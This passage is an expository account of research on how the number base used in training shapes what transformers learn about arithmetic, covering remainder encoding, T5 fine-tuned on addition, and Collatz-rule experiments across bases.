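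The base used in training affects which remainders a network learns to encode. When Fu and colleagues trained models on base-ten addition, the number vectors encoded remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. After training on base-15 addition, they encoded remainders for 3, 5 and 15, the divisors of 15 above 1. This is fairly direct evidence that transformers have no built-in preference for ten. But after training in base 16, probes for remainders did no better than chance, so networks do not always learn remainders that match the base.

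Learning a base from scratch also takes many examples. In *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) fine-tuned T5, a model pretrained on text, on 1,000 additions. With a marker after each digit to show its place value, T5 added base-ten numbers of up to 15 digits almost perfectly. Given only 1,000 examples, models without pretraining failed on 15-digit sums in every base tested. An ordinary corpus may contain more than 1,000 sums in base 9, but they are scattered among far more sums in base ten.

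Even with equal training, some bases may suit a task better than others. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) examines how the base affects the number of different examples small transformers need to generalize. It builds on a 2025 study by Charton and Narayanan, who trained transformers on hundreds of millions of examples based on the Collatz rule, which halves even numbers and triples odd ones before adding 1. Accuracy depended strongly on the base, although every network had far more examples than it could memorize. GPT-4's advantage in base 8 over base 9 could likewise come partly from the bases themselves.
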